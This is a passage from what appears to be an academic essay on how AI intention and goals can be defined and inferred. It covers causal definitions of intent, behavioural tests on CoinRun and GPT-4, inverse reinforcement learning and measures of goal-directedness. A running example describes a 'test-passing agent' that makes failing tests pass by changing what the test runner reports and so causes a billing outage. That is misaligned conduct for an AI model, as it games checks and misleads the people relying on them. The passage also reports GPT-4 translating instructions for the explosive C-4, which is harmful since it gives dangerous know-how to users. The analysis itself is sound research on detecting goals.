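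Ward and colleagues found two faults in this addition. Suppose a video service earns reward whenever its user watches what it recommends, and earns the most when the user falls asleep with the app running. Under the amended definition, the service intends the user to fall asleep because that is the best possible result, even though it has no way of causing it. The service also does not intend the user to watch while awake, even though that is why it recommended anything. Likewise, if the best possible result for the surgeon is a complete cure, and the patient instead gains ten good years, the surgeon did not intend those years.

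### Three refinements

To fix this, Ward and colleagues use three steps to define which outcomes an agent intends to cause directly, without looking for the best one.

In the first version, an agent intended its action to cause an outcome if some other action would have been at least as good, had that action been guaranteed to cause the outcome too. Alice waters her plants to make them grow. If they were certain to grow anyway, she would be at least as happy not watering them, so she intends them to grow. The definition also classifies the surgeon's intentions correctly. If the patient were certain to live ten good years without the operation, the surgeon would have no reason to operate, so she intended those years. But if the patient were certain to die without the operation, not operating would be no more attractive to her, so she did not intend the death.

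The second version allows for several reasons at once, as in the case of Louis. Alice gives to a charity because she wants to help people, wants her friends to think well of her, and gets a tax deduction. She also ends up on its mailing list. Suppose each of the three benefits is worth 4 to her and the donation costs her 5, so that giving is worth 7. If one benefit were guaranteed whether or not she gave, she would still give, because keeping the money would be worth only 4, but if any two were guaranteed, she would keep the money, because that would be worth 8. Each benefit therefore belongs to a smallest set whose guarantee would lead her to keep the money, so she intends each of them. Being on the mailing list belongs to no such set, because leaving it out never changes her choice.

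With these figures, the definition also implies, oddly, that Alice intends any two of the benefits together but not all three, because two are already enough. It determines whether she intends each combination, but it doesn't give a single complete list of what she intends.

The third version allows for chance. A spy sends signals to enemy submarines to lure them into a minefield, which may be to the east or the west. He intends them to go east if the minefield is there, and west otherwise. Sometimes his signal doesn't arrive, and a submarine picks a direction at random and sails into the mines anyway. He wanted that to happen, but he didn't intentionally cause it. Ward and colleagues therefore relate an intention to the settings in which the agent causes the outcome, where a setting fixes everything in the model that chance decides.

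In the formal definition, the agent follows a policy π, a rule that determines what it does given what it observes. It intentionally causes some outcomes O in a setting e if there is a set of variables Y that includes O, a set of settings W for each of those variables that includes e for everything in O, and an alternative policy π′ in the reference set, such that:

expected utility of π ≤ expected utility of π′ when, in the settings W, the variables in Y take the values that π would give them

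Finally, Y and W must be minimal, meaning that no smaller part of them would satisfy the other conditions. This excludes the newsletter and the submarine that went astray.

From this, Ward and colleagues prove that an agent intends only outcomes that its decision causes, according to its own model of the world, so the video service can't intend its user to fall asleep. They also prove that an outcome can be intended only if a causal path runs from the agent's decision, through the outcome, to something the agent values. So if nothing that the test-passing agent values depends on billing, it did not intend the outage, and we can establish this from a causal diagram without any numbers. When such a path does exist, the outcome is intended under some choice of probabilities and utilities, but may not be under others.

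### The garage fire

In the paper's simplest example, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire also destroys Alice's car, as he knew it would. Suppose the payout is worth 100 to Bob, losing the garage costs him 40, and he doesn't care about the car. Burning the garage is then worth 60 to him, and leaving it alone is worth 0.

| What happens even without a fire | Value of burning | Value of not burning | Does Bob intend it? |
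|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60 | 0 | |
| The insurer pays out | 60 | 100 | Yes |
| Alice's car is a wreck | 60 | 0 | No |

Bob intended the payout, because he would rather keep his garage if the insurer were going to pay anyway. He did not intend to wreck the car, since he would still start the fire even if the car were going to be wrecked anyway.

The verdicts don't depend on the exact figures, as long as the payout is worth more to Bob than the garage and he is indifferent to the car or only a little sorry about it.

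But suppose Bob dislikes Alice, and seeing her car wrecked would be worth 30 to him. Burning is now worth 90. A guaranteed payout still makes not burning worth 100, so it removes his reason by itself, and he does not intend the wreck. If the wreck would be worth 50 to him, burning is worth 110. A guaranteed payout makes not burning worth only 100 and a guaranteed wreck makes it worth 50, but together they make it worth 150, so he intends both. The verdict changes when his pleasure in the wreck exceeds 40, the value of the garage, because above that point he would burn the garage for the sake of the wreck alone. (This treats the loss of the garage as part of the cost of starting the fire, with no variable of its own.)

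That boundary is reasonable and exact. But whether Bob intended to destroy the car can then depend on whether his spite is worth 39 or 41, and there may be no fact about Bob that precise.

Under the law, Bob obliquely intended to destroy the car, however much or little he enjoyed it, because he knew that the fire would almost certainly destroy it. Ward and colleagues reach a different answer because they set out to capture only direct intent, and so leave out the sixth of Ashton's requirements. Both answers are definite, and neither results from a mistake about the facts.

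### Tests on learning agents and language models

An observer rarely knows an AI system's utilities or its model of the world, so Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural definition. It tests whether the agent changes what it does when the outcome is guaranteed, instead of comparing utilities. They prove that the two definitions agree if the agent acts optimally under every possible change to its environment and switches to the alternative when two policies are equally good.

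They first applied this to published experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which the player avoids enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In the usual version, the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level. In 2022, Lauro Langosco di Langosco and colleagues placed the coin directly in front of an agent trained on that version, and the agent ignored it and ran to the end. By the behavioural test, the agent did not intend to get the coin. An agent trained with coins in many places collected the coin and stopped heading for the end of the level, so by the same test it did intend to get the coin.

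The first result is convincing evidence that the agent had not learned to seek coins. It less clearly satisfies the definition, because putting a coin in front of the agent makes the coin easy to get but doesn't guarantee that the agent gets it. A stricter test would credit the agent with the coin at the start and see whether it still ran to the right. Ruling out the coin as one of several reasons would also require guaranteeing it in combination with other outcomes. Even 20 outcomes have more than a million combinations, and Ward and colleagues accept that checking them all is infeasible. They conclude only that the coin was not a sufficient reason by itself.

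They then tried the test on the language model GPT-4, guaranteeing an outcome by adding a sentence to the prompt. When a user wrote that he thought he was having a heart attack and asked whether to chew aspirin, GPT-4's advice was to call for emergency help and not to treat himself. When he added that an ambulance was on its way, the advice changed to chewing an ordinary aspirin unless he was allergic. From this change, they inferred that GPT-4 had intended him to get medical help. In another test, they instructed GPT-4 to make the user say "banana", and its replies hinted at a long yellow fruit. The hints stopped if the user had already said "banana", but not if he had said "apple".

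In the last test, a user asked GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making the explosive C-4, and it did. When he added that he already knew how to make C-4, it refused. Applied naively, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him to make explosives, because it changed its behaviour when his knowledge was guaranteed. Ward and colleagues suggest two other explanations. GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user mentioned C-4. In that case it did not intend to teach him to make explosives, just as a man who runs over a stranger without realising it is his uncle does not intend to run over his uncle. Or GPT-4 may have known all along, and the mention of C-4 made it give more weight to avoiding harm and less to being helpful. In that case it may have intended to teach him after all.

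Any experiment of this kind has the same difficulty, because a sentence added to guarantee one outcome also gives the model other information, and the model may be responding to that. Even in the heart attack case, the news about the ambulance changes what a sensible adviser would say next, whatever the adviser had intended before. The tests, from 2024, are a few demonstration dialogues with a model now several generations old. They show how one might apply the definition to a language model, but they provide little evidence about what current models intend.

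### Agents that act imperfectly

The two definitions agree only if the agent always acts optimally, and real agents don't. *Towards Responsible AI*, Filip Cano Córdoba's 2025 doctoral thesis, gives three reasons why an agent that intends something may pursue it imperfectly. Its training may have ended too early, it may be balancing several goals, or it may have learned in an environment slightly different from the one it now acts in.

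Cano Córdoba and colleagues therefore measure intention by degree. They take an event, such as a car hitting a pedestrian, and calculate three probabilities: the highest that any reasonable policy could give the event (P_max), the lowest (P_min), and the one that the agent's own policy gives it (P_agent). From these they define two quantities:

- scope of agency = P_max − P_min
- intention quotient = (P_agent − P_min) / (P_max − P_min)

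Suppose a car could make the probability of hitting a pedestrian anywhere from 20% to 70%, and its actual policy makes it 60%. The scope of agency is 0.5 and the intention quotient is (0.6 − 0.2) / 0.5, or 0.8, so the car is behaving much like one that is trying to hit the pedestrian. If it could only have moved the probability between 68% and 70%, a high quotient would mean little, because the car had almost no influence over the result. To assess a sequence of events, Cano Córdoba and colleagues average the quotients, giving more weight to the moments when the agent had more influence.

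They tested this in a simulation of a car approaching a crossing on a slippery road, with a parked truck hiding a pedestrian. If the average scope of agency was at least 0.5, they counted a quotient of at least 0.75 as evidence that the car had intended the collision and a quotient of at most 0.25 as evidence that it had not. They compared the car's policy only with policies that kept the car moving when no pedestrian was within 15 metres, so that failing to crawl along an empty road would not count as evidence of intention.

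In the original sequence, the quotient was 0.73, but the scope of agency was only 0.18, so the evidence was too weak to decide. Further scenarios varied how slippery the road was, how cautious the pedestrian was, and whether the truck blocked the view. After 21 scenarios, the quotient had reached 0.84 and the scope of agency 0.50, enough to conclude that the car showed evidence of intending the collision. In a comparison of three driving policies, the first gave this result again. The second had a quotient of 0.53 after 100 scenarios, and the procedure stopped without a verdict. The third had a quotient of 0.14, which was clear evidence of not intending the collision.

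It seems right to allow for a case like the second car. A driver who is somewhat careless about pedestrians, or who weighs their safety against getting home, shouldn't have to be classed as either a murderer or innocent. The thresholds are a matter of choice, and the thesis compares them to the different standards of proof in criminal and civil trials. It also gives a graded version of Cohen and Levesque's persistence, in which an agent is committed to a goal if, from some point on, its quotient stays high for as long as the goal is neither hopeless nor practically certain.

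But the measure can't distinguish an aim from a side effect that always comes with it. By burning his garage, Bob raises the probability that Alice's car is destroyed from 0 to 1, the largest possible increase, so his intention quotient is 1 for the wreck as well as for the payout. Scenarios that separate the two could help, such as one where Alice parked elsewhere and Bob could choose whether to burn her car too. But the automatic methods in the 2023 paper keep only scenarios that end in the event under investigation, so they would discard those in which Bob collects the insurance and leaves the car alone.

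Cano Córdoba and colleagues claim only to measure evidence of intention, partly because their method has no access to the agent's beliefs. For example, a car that mistakes a pedestrian for a shadow may behave exactly like one that is trying to hit her.

### Whether the inputs are exact

None of these definitions calculates an intention from nothing. The table lists what an investigator has to supply before each one gives an answer.

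| Definition | What an investigator must supply |
|---|---|
| Cohen and Levesque | The agent's beliefs, the futures it has chosen, and how both change over time |
| Rao and Georgeff | The agent's beliefs, desires and intentions |
| Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner | Variables and their causal links, the agent's probabilities and utilities, and the alternative actions |
| Ward and colleagues, from the agent's point of view | The same, with policies in place of single actions, and the settings that chance decides |
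| Ward and colleagues, from behaviour | A causal model that the observer shares with the agent, and what the agent would do under each change to it |
| Cano Córdoba and colleagues | A correct model of the environment, the agent's policy, an event to test, the policies to compare, and three thresholds |

Once the inputs are fixed, formal definitions give exact answers, which makes them useful for locating disagreements. Two people who disagree about whether Bob intended to wreck the car can check whether they differ over how much he hated Alice, what he could have done instead, or whether oblique intent counts, where they might otherwise only have repeated their positions.

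But the exact-intention assumption requires one definite answer for each agent, and the definitions give one only after the inputs are fixed. Some inputs, such as the agent's utilities, are supposed to be facts about the agent, but they may be no more definite than the intention they are meant to explain. The investigator supplies others, such as the reference set. It is hard to see what fact about the man who took the job to impress his girlfriend would make not working, or the other job, the right comparison. The choice of variables can also change the answer.

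Changing the inputs can change the facts about what someone intended. With one reference set, the man intended to earn $1,000, and with the other, he did not. A defender could compare different inputs to different units of measurement, as Davidson did with competing interpretations, but the comparison fails because changing units doesn't change the facts.

A better defence is that we often don't need exact inputs. Bob intended the payout whether the garage was worth 20 or 80 to him, and whether he was indifferent to Alice's car or slightly sorry about it. We could say that an agent definitely intends an outcome if the definition gives that answer for every acceptable set of inputs, much as supervaluationists treat vague words like "old". If we know only that Bob's pleasure in the wreck was worth between 20 and 60 to him, he definitely intended the payout, but whether he intended the wreck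 is indeterminate. This approach doesn't give an exact answer for every outcome, but it gives reliable answers for some, which may be the ones that matter.

It still requires some knowledge of the inputs. For a simple planning program, an engineer can look up the utilities if she wrote them herself. For a trained system like the test-passing agent, she can't simply read them off the reward function, as Christiano warned. She would have to infer them from something else, most obviously the agent's behavior.

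## What behaviour can and cannot reveal about goals

Inverse reinforcement learning is the standard technique for inferring a reward function from behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an engineer writes a reward function and a program learns to collect as much reward as it can. In the inverse problem, an observer looks for a reward function that would explain what an agent does. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell gave three algorithms for this in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). They wanted to model how people and animals learn, and to build agents that do well at a task. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that they thought a reward function often describes behaviour much more briefly than a policy, the rule for what the agent does in every situation.

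The problem has a trivial solution, which Ng and Russell pointed out. If the reward is zero whatever the agent does, all its options are equally good, so any behaviour is optimal. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* calls solutions like this silly, and Ng and Russell excluded them by looking for a reward that clearly favours the observed behaviour over the alternatives. But the zero reward fits the behaviour just as well, so they excluded it because of what they wanted a reward function for, not because of anything the agent did.

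### Separating goals from mistakes

The problem gets worse if the agent makes mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, split the explanation of a policy into a reward function R and a planner p, which turns a reward function into actions and contains all the agent's rationality and biases. A pair fits the observed policy π if p(R) = π.

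Suppose the coding agent watches the developer to learn what she wants. Whenever a test fails, she can repair the code or edit the test, and she always repairs the code. At least three pairs fit this behaviour.

| Planner | Reward for repairing | Reward for editing | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational: picks the higher reward | 1 | 0 | Repairs |
| Anti-rational: picks the lower reward | −1 | 0 | Repairs |
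| Indifferent: repairs whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 | Repairs |

If the programmer plans rationally, she wants the code repaired, and the coding agent can help by repairing it. If she plans anti-rationally, she hates repairing code but does it every time, so the agent would help her by editing the tests instead. If she is indifferent, nothing the agent does matters to her.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any reward function and any policy, there is a planner that maps one to the other. The proof takes one line, because the planner can ignore the reward function and always produce that policy. So without assumptions about the planner, behaviour doesn't rule out any reward function.

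This matters to anyone acting on the developer's behalf. Suppose repairing and editing could each be worth anything from −1 to 1 to her. Whichever the coding agent chooses, that option may be worth −1 and the other 1, a loss of 2. Its safest choice is to toss a coin, which limits the expected loss to 1. Tom Everitt and colleagues proved more generally that no policy can guarantee a loss below half the worst possible loss.

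### Why simplicity doesn't help

A natural objection is that the anti-rational and indifferent planners are contrived, and that an observer should prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann test this objection by measuring the complexity of a planner and reward function pair as the length of the shortest program that generates it.

1. Any pair that fits also generates the policy, so no pair can be much shorter than the shortest description of the policy.
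2. Anyone who has the policy can turn it into a useless pair with a few more lines of code. One such pair is a planner that ignores rewards, together with a reward of zero. Another is a planner that picks whatever earns most immediately, together with a reward of 1 for whatever the person in fact does and 0 for everything else. These pairs are therefore about as short as any pair can be.
3. Putting a minus sign in front of both the planner and the reward leaves the behaviour unchanged and adds almost nothing to the length. So simplicity can't distinguish a goal from its exact opposite.

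They also argue that any pair we would accept as reasonable is longer than the useless ones. Suppose the developer repairs code on most days but edits tests on the night before a release. She may be giving in to pressure against her better judgment, or she may care more about releasing on time than about sound tests. A reasonable pair has to specify which, and the policy doesn't contain that information. The pair also has to specify how strong each bias is. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what is irrational, and the same person may change her mind.

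The steps about useless and reversed pairs are proofs, given a "reasonable" programming language. Some such condition is necessary, because one could invent a language in which the pair we favour has the code "0" and every other pair is very long. Armstrong and Mindermann require only that operations such as finding a maximum or adding a minus sign take short programs, which seems mild. The claim that the reasonable pair is longer is only a conjecture. But even if it is false, the reversed pair remains a candidate, and an assistant that accepted it would work against the person it was meant to help.

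More data of the same kind would not help, because the theorem assumes that the observer knows the developer's whole policy, including what she would do in situations that have never come up. The observer would learn nothing new from watching her handle another thousand failing tests. Moving her to a new project may not help either, since the two minus signs cancel there as well.

Armstrong and Mindermann's argument resembles Kripke's about "plus" and "quus", although Kripke's sceptic allows access to every fact about the speaker, whereas their observer has only behaviour. They don't conclude that preferences are unknowable. People regularly judge each other's preferences and often agree, so they must share assumptions that they didn't get from observation. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, which cover both which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational.

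### Assuming that the agent is rational

The most common such assumption is that the agent is rational, perhaps with some random errors. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out how much an observer could then learn about the agent's reward function from unlimited data. They found that behaviour usually narrows the reward function down to a set of candidates, but not to a single one, which they call partial identifiability.

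One source of ambiguity is potential shaping, which Ng and colleagues described in 1999. It adds an amount to the reward for each step:

new reward = old reward + γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state)

Here γ is the discount factor, the weight on a reward that comes one step later, and Φ is any function that assigns a number to each state (zero where the task ends). Suppose the test-passing agent earns 10 for finishing a repair, which takes two steps, and γ is 0.9. From the start, the repair is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. If the half-finished repair has a Φ of 6 and the starting state has a Φ of 0, the agent earns 5.4 for getting halfway and 4 for finishing, so the repair is still worth 5.4 + 0.9 × 4 = 9. The agent loses 6 if it undoes the half-finished repair, so it can't gain by going back and forth. Every plan from the start has the same value as before, so the agent behaves the same way.

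An agent rewarded only for the finished repair values getting halfway just as a means, while an agent also rewarded for getting halfway values it partly for its own sake. This difference matters for intention, but an observer can't tell which reward function an agent has by watching it in one environment, even if she knows that it is perfectly rational.

Random errors can make goals easier to infer. Suppose a reviewer compares pairs of patches and is less likely to pick the worse one when the difference in value is larger. On the standard model, if she picks patch A over patch B 73% of the time, A is worth 1 unit more to her, and if she picks it 88% of the time, it is worth 2 units more. If she never made mistakes, her choices would show which patch she preferred but not by how much. Skalse and colleagues prove that enough noisy comparisons between all possible sequences of steps would determine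 the reward for everything that can actually happen. But this requires people to make mistakes at exactly the rates given by the model. They accept that real people rarely choose this way, and they don't analyse what happens when the model is wrong.

Ambiguity is often harmless. An engineer who only wants a program that does the task as well as the expert, in the same environment, can use any member of the family that has the same best policies. The trouble starts when the environment changes. Suppose an agent finishes its work by running a test suite that, because of a bad network, passes half the time. If it values a pass at 10 and a failure at 0, it expects 5 from running the suite. If it values a failure at 10 and a pass at 0, it also expects 5. Once somebody fixes the network and the suite passes 90% of the time, those values become 9 and 1, and an agent with an alternative worth 5 would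 run the suite in one case but not in the other. Skalse and colleagues prove that, for many kinds of data, the learned reward function may imply almost anything wherever the new environment works differently from the old one. (Their proof relies on rewards that depend on how an action turns out.)

### Watching an agent in several environments

The same sensitivity to change can also be useful, because an observer who sees both environments can rule out rewards that fit only one. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, study agents that maximise their reward plus a bonus for varying their actions. In a single environment, the rewards that fit the policy are exactly those of the form:

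reward(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ × (expected v of the next state)

In this formula, π(a | s) is how often the agent takes action a in state s, λ is the size of the bonus for variety, and v(s) is how much reward, including the bonus, the agent can expect from state s onwards. The observer can choose any function v and get a reward that fits. With 5 states and 3 actions, for example, the observer has 15 rewards to find. The probabilities in each state add up to 1, so the policy supplies only 10 independent numbers and leaves 5 free.

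A second environment supplies another 10 numbers. Cao and colleagues prove that if the reward is the same in both environments and their dynamics or discount factors differ enough, the observer can recover the reward up to an added constant, which makes no difference to behaviour. This could show whether an agent values something as a means or as an end. If the test-passing agent still stops halfway when a half-finished repair can no longer be completed, then it values reaching that point apart from the finished repair.

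Recent work has extended these results without removing the limits. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that, in a fixed environment with much more general states and actions, shaping remains possible and the observer learns nothing about situations the agent never reaches. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) emphasises that these limits come from the model, not from any particular estimation method. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reports that an observer can also recover the reward exactly if she knows some policy that would earn an expected reward of zero in every state. For instance, she might know that doing nothing always earns the agent zero reward, but she would have to learn this from something other than the agent's behaviour.

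Goals are harder to infer from behaviour when agents respond to one another. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) finds that, in this setting, an observer who sees only one fixed pair of policies may be unable to identify the reward exactly. Its goal is therefore to find a reward that leads to roughly the same strategic behaviour, but even this is sometimes impossible.

An agent's beliefs can also be mistaken for part of its goals. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026) reviews research on how people choose routes and activities, and warns that if a model leaves out relevant facts, the learned reward can reflect the agent's beliefs and constraints as well as its goals. For example, the test-passing agent may not have known that billing used the date function, or it may have known and not cared. If the model assumes that it knew, the learned reward will give billing no value.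 Observing the agent on ten more projects with hidden dependencies would only seem to confirm this.

All of these results assume that the observer already knows how the agent turns rewards into actions, so none of them answers Armstrong and Mindermann. Without that knowledge, the reversed pair still fits the agent's behaviour in every environment.

### Intervening and looking inside

An experimenter can choose informative environments instead of waiting for them. Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh showed that suitable choices can identify an optimal agent's reward up to its scale and an added constant. Experiments also help separate beliefs from goals. For example, the experimenter can tell the test-passing agent that billing uses the date function and see whether it still makes the same change.

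It is harder to separate goals from mistakes. Suppose the company postpones a release to see what the developer does, and she goes back to repairing code. This shows that the deadline caused her to edit tests, but it would have had that effect whether she was giving in to pressure or deliberately putting the release first. If she undoes her edits the next morning, we would naturally infer that they were a mistake, because we assume that people know better what they want when they are rested. That assumption is normative, and no further experiments on her behaviour would prove it.

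Looking inside the agent can reveal more than its behaviour does. Armstrong and Mindermann describe Alice, who is playing poker against Bob and holds a hand that only one pair of cards could beat. Bob's confident betting suggests he may have that pair. Alice calls his bet, and two goals that are exact opposites here could explain why. She may want the money and be relying on the odds, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and be relying on his confidence.

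If Alice were a program, we could read her code to see whether it estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if that chance is above 50%, or estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below 50%. We could identify her goal this way only if the variable labelled as her chance of winning really represents that. For a human Alice, we would have to find the corresponding brain states and establish what they mean. Inspection can therefore identify goals that behaviour leaves undetermined, but, like Chalmers's proposed thought log, it depends on a theory of what inner states represent.

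One way to avoid stating such a theory is to learn from examples. In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024), Xu and Rivera trained classifiers to recognise goal-directedness from a network's internal activity. The classifiers were over 70% accurate in one setting, but Xu and Rivera called their results inconclusive. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) combines experiments that change an agent's environment with inspection of its internal activity to read its beliefs and plans. This seems more promising than either method alone, since inspection may show that an agent acting against its apparent goal has a false belief.

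### Measuring whether a system has a goal at all

Inverse reinforcement learning assumes that a system has a goal. Two measures based on Dennett's intentional stance instead quantify how useful it is to describe the system as having one.

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare two kinds of explanation. A device reacts to its inputs by fixed rules, and an agent pursues a goal. They start by giving these explanations equal odds and then update on the system's behaviour:

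P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) / [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)]

One experiment compared two explanations for the movements of a triangle on a grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. The agent explanation was that the triangle was heading for one of the balloons, with occasional errors. The device explanation was that its next move depended only on its last move and on what was in front of it. When the triangle went round in circles for 25 steps, the odds favoured the device explanation by more than 200 million to one. They favoured the agent explanation by more than 900 to one when the triangle went straight to a balloon, and by even more when it took 66 steps to reach a balloon only 36 steps away, because simple reactions would hardly ever get it there.

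The results depend on which explanations the observer considers. In one run, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. It was classed as a device if agents had to keep a single goal, but as an agent if they could occasionally change goals. When it followed the walls, it was classed as a device, though it might have counted as an agent if the list of possible goals had included avoiding walls as well as reaching balloons. Orseau and colleagues accept this dependence and call the probability that a system is an agent subjective. They consider the thermostat a borderline case because "start heating if it is too cold" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple.

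MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, ask how much better one can predict a system by assuming that it pursues a given goal than by guessing at random. They call their measure maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. For each level of competence, they find the most random behaviour that achieves it. They then take whichever of these best predicts what the system does. For a single choice with n options, this gives:

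MEG = (average log-probability of the system's choices under the best such prediction) − log(1/n)

Suppose a mouse can go left or right and there is cheese on one side. If it goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best prediction of its choice has an average log-probability of −0.50, while random guessing has −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options. A mouse that moves at random scores 0, as does any system that can't affect what it supposedly wants.

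MacDermott and colleagues note that a mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, and they suggest giving a negative score to behaviour that does worse than chance. The convention is sensible, but the unsigned measure has the same problem as the reversed pair because it can't distinguish a mouse that wants cheese from one that wants to avoid it.

The measure also works when the goal is unknown, by taking the best score over a class of possible goals. But if that class includes the goal of doing exactly what the system does, any system that acts predictably gets the highest possible score, even one that goes round in circles. The observer has to exclude such goals for the measure to be informative.

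Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Some of their cases are only mildly troubling, such as a mouse in a maze without cheese, where random wandering looks the same as searching for cheese. A goal-directedness score of zero seems right there, as long as we read it as a lack of evidence that the mouse wants cheese and not as evidence that it doesn't. Their more serious objection is that the same behaviour may fit both a goal and a more detailed version of it. A tennis player who aims to win a match may behave just like one who aims to win it in under two hours, and an agent that always finishes by noon might aim to pass the tests, or to pass them by noon. We can test for a particular extra condition, but there are always others we haven't tested.

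Existing measures of goal-directedness tend to conflate wanting something with being able to get it. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) tries to separate the two by first estimating what an agent is capable of. It then scores the agent 1 if it makes full use of its capabilities on a task and 0 if it does no better than chance, so an agent with limited capabilities can still score 1. The score measures how fully an agent pursues a task that somebody has specified. It doesn't reveal which other goals the agent may have.

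### Hidden goals and missing goals

Even if nobody can infer a goal from behaviour, the goal may still exist. Suppose two bank accounts hold £10,000 between them. Each has a balance, even though nobody can work it out from the total alone. By contrast, no measurement can show how much of a rectangular field's area is due to its length and how much to its width, because that question has no answer.

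We can't tell from the theorems about inference which of these cases an agent's goals resemble. Skalse and colleagues assume that there is a true reward function and ask whether data would identify it, so their results can't show that there isn't one. The results count against the claim that anyone can find out what an agent intends from behaviour alone, but not against the claim that there is a fact about what it intends. Rajcic and Søgaard make a similar point about measures of goal-directedness: "Absence of measurement isn't evidence of absence". Their thesis is about measurement, and it would take a further argument to show that goals themselves depend on the observer.

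A high score also does not show that a system has a goal, unless one accepts Dennett's view. It shows that it is useful to describe the system as pursuing a goal, which Dennett, unlike Fodor, considers roughly enough for having one.

Two programs could play the same chess moves even though only one divides into a goal and a planner. One searches for the move with the highest score, and its code contains the scoring rule separately from the search. The other looks up each move in a vast table. An observer who sees only the moves can't tell which program made them, so she can't tell whether there is a scoring rule to discover, because the lookup program may not have one.

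Not every ambiguity in the mathematics reflects a missing fact. Engineers often write a cost function and have a program minimise it. Reversing both the planner and the reward would describe this program as wanting high costs but always choosing low ones, which is absurd as a claim about what it wants and changes only the notation. For the developer, the same reversal would make a real difference, because someone who always did the opposite of what she wanted would presumably be frustrated. It is not obvious which case applies to a trained system like the test-passing agent, and more observations of its behaviour would not tell us.

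## How the answer changes with the level of description

Before working out what an agent intends, an observer must decide what counts as the agent and which facts about it to record. An observer of the test-passing agent might record each line it types, each task it finishes, or a year's changes to the company's software. The exact-intention assumption requires that the observer reach the same conclusion about the agent's intentions from all of these descriptions.

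### Levels of abstraction

The philosopher Luciano Floridi and the computer scientist Jeff Sanders borrowed the term "level of abstraction" from computer science. They define it as a set of observables, each of which is a variable with a stated meaning and range of values, such as the air temperature in a room in whole degrees. Someone tasting a wine records its colour and acidity, while someone buying it records the maker, the price and the number of bottles. Both descriptions are correct, but no one can work out the wine's acidity from the buyer's.

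In 2004, Floridi and Sanders applied this method to agency. They defined an agent, at a given level, as a system that is interactive (it and its surroundings act on each other), autonomous (it can change its state without an outside cause) and adaptable (it can change its own rules based on experience).

In the early 1960s, Donald Michie used about 300 matchboxes to build a machine that played noughts and crosses, and whether it seems adaptable depends on the level of description. Each box stood for a position and held coloured beads for the possible moves, and Michie drew a bead at random to choose the machine's move. After a win, he added beads to the boxes the machine had used, and after a loss he took some away. Someone who watches a single game sees no learning, while someone who watches two hundred sees the machine improve and may call it adaptable. But someone who knows the procedure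 for the beads sees one fixed rule.

Floridi denies that this is relativism, because people can judge a level by how well it serves the purpose of the description. He and Sanders ask only that anyone who calls something an agent state the level they are using.

The neuroscientist David Marr also distinguished levels, but he did so because he thought a full explanation of a system such as human vision had to cover what it computes and why, the steps by which it computes it, and the physical parts that carry out those steps. A cash register, for example, adds up prices. It adds them digit by digit from the right, carrying as it goes, and might use gears or a chip. These explanations can't conflict because they answer different questions.

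Marr's levels therefore cause less trouble for exact intentions. We could say that an intention belongs to the account of what the agent computes and why, and that the other two accounts explain how the agent acts on it. But we would still have to choose which variables to use, because "it makes failing tests pass" and "it makes the test runner report a pass" both describe what the test-passing agent computes.

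### Four conditions and a thermostat

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that whether a system is an agent depends on a "reference frame" that somebody has to choose. Their definition, adapted from the philosopher Xabier Barandiaran and colleagues, requires an agent to have a boundary, be the source of its own actions, have a goal, and adapt its behavior to reach it. They argue that each condition depends on a choice, and a thermostat illustrates how.

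We could draw the system's boundary around the thermostat alone, or include the heater, or include the person who sets the dial. The system chooses its own target only in the last case. Niels Bohr made a similar point about a person with a stick, who may use it as part of the body or handle it as an object.

Whether the thermostat is the source of its actions depends on which variables we include in our causal model. A bird is the source of its wingbeats, but a wall that a wrecking ball knocks over is not the source of its fall. If we record only the room's temperature and the state of the heater, the thermostat may look more like the wall, because only a fall in temperature makes it act.

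Goals are easy to find in anything. Even a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees fits the goal of doing so. Abel and colleagues add that we could credit a rock with the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. To exclude such goals, we need a further principle, such as a preference for simple explanations, and they regard the choice of principle as part of the frame.

A working thermostat adapts to the cold if any change in its output counts as adapting. But it always responds to the same temperature in the same way, so it doesn't adapt if adapting requires a change in its rule.

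Abel and colleagues describe their argument as purely philosophical, and they leave a formal proof and a precise definition of a reference frame to later work. Their case is stronger for some of the conditions than for others. A person and a person holding a stick are different things, so it isn't surprising that their abilities differ. Abel and colleagues anticipate this objection and reply that the other three conditions also depend on a frame, so their argument doesn't rest on the boundary alone. The argument about goals shows that an observer needs a principle to exclude silly ones. Abel and colleagues call the choice of principle arbitrary, but scientists also need principles to exclude silly theories that fit all the data, and few people conclude that the choice between theories is arbitrary. Abel and colleagues themselves suggest that observers could select frames by how well those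 frames predict or explain, following Dennett's intentional stance.

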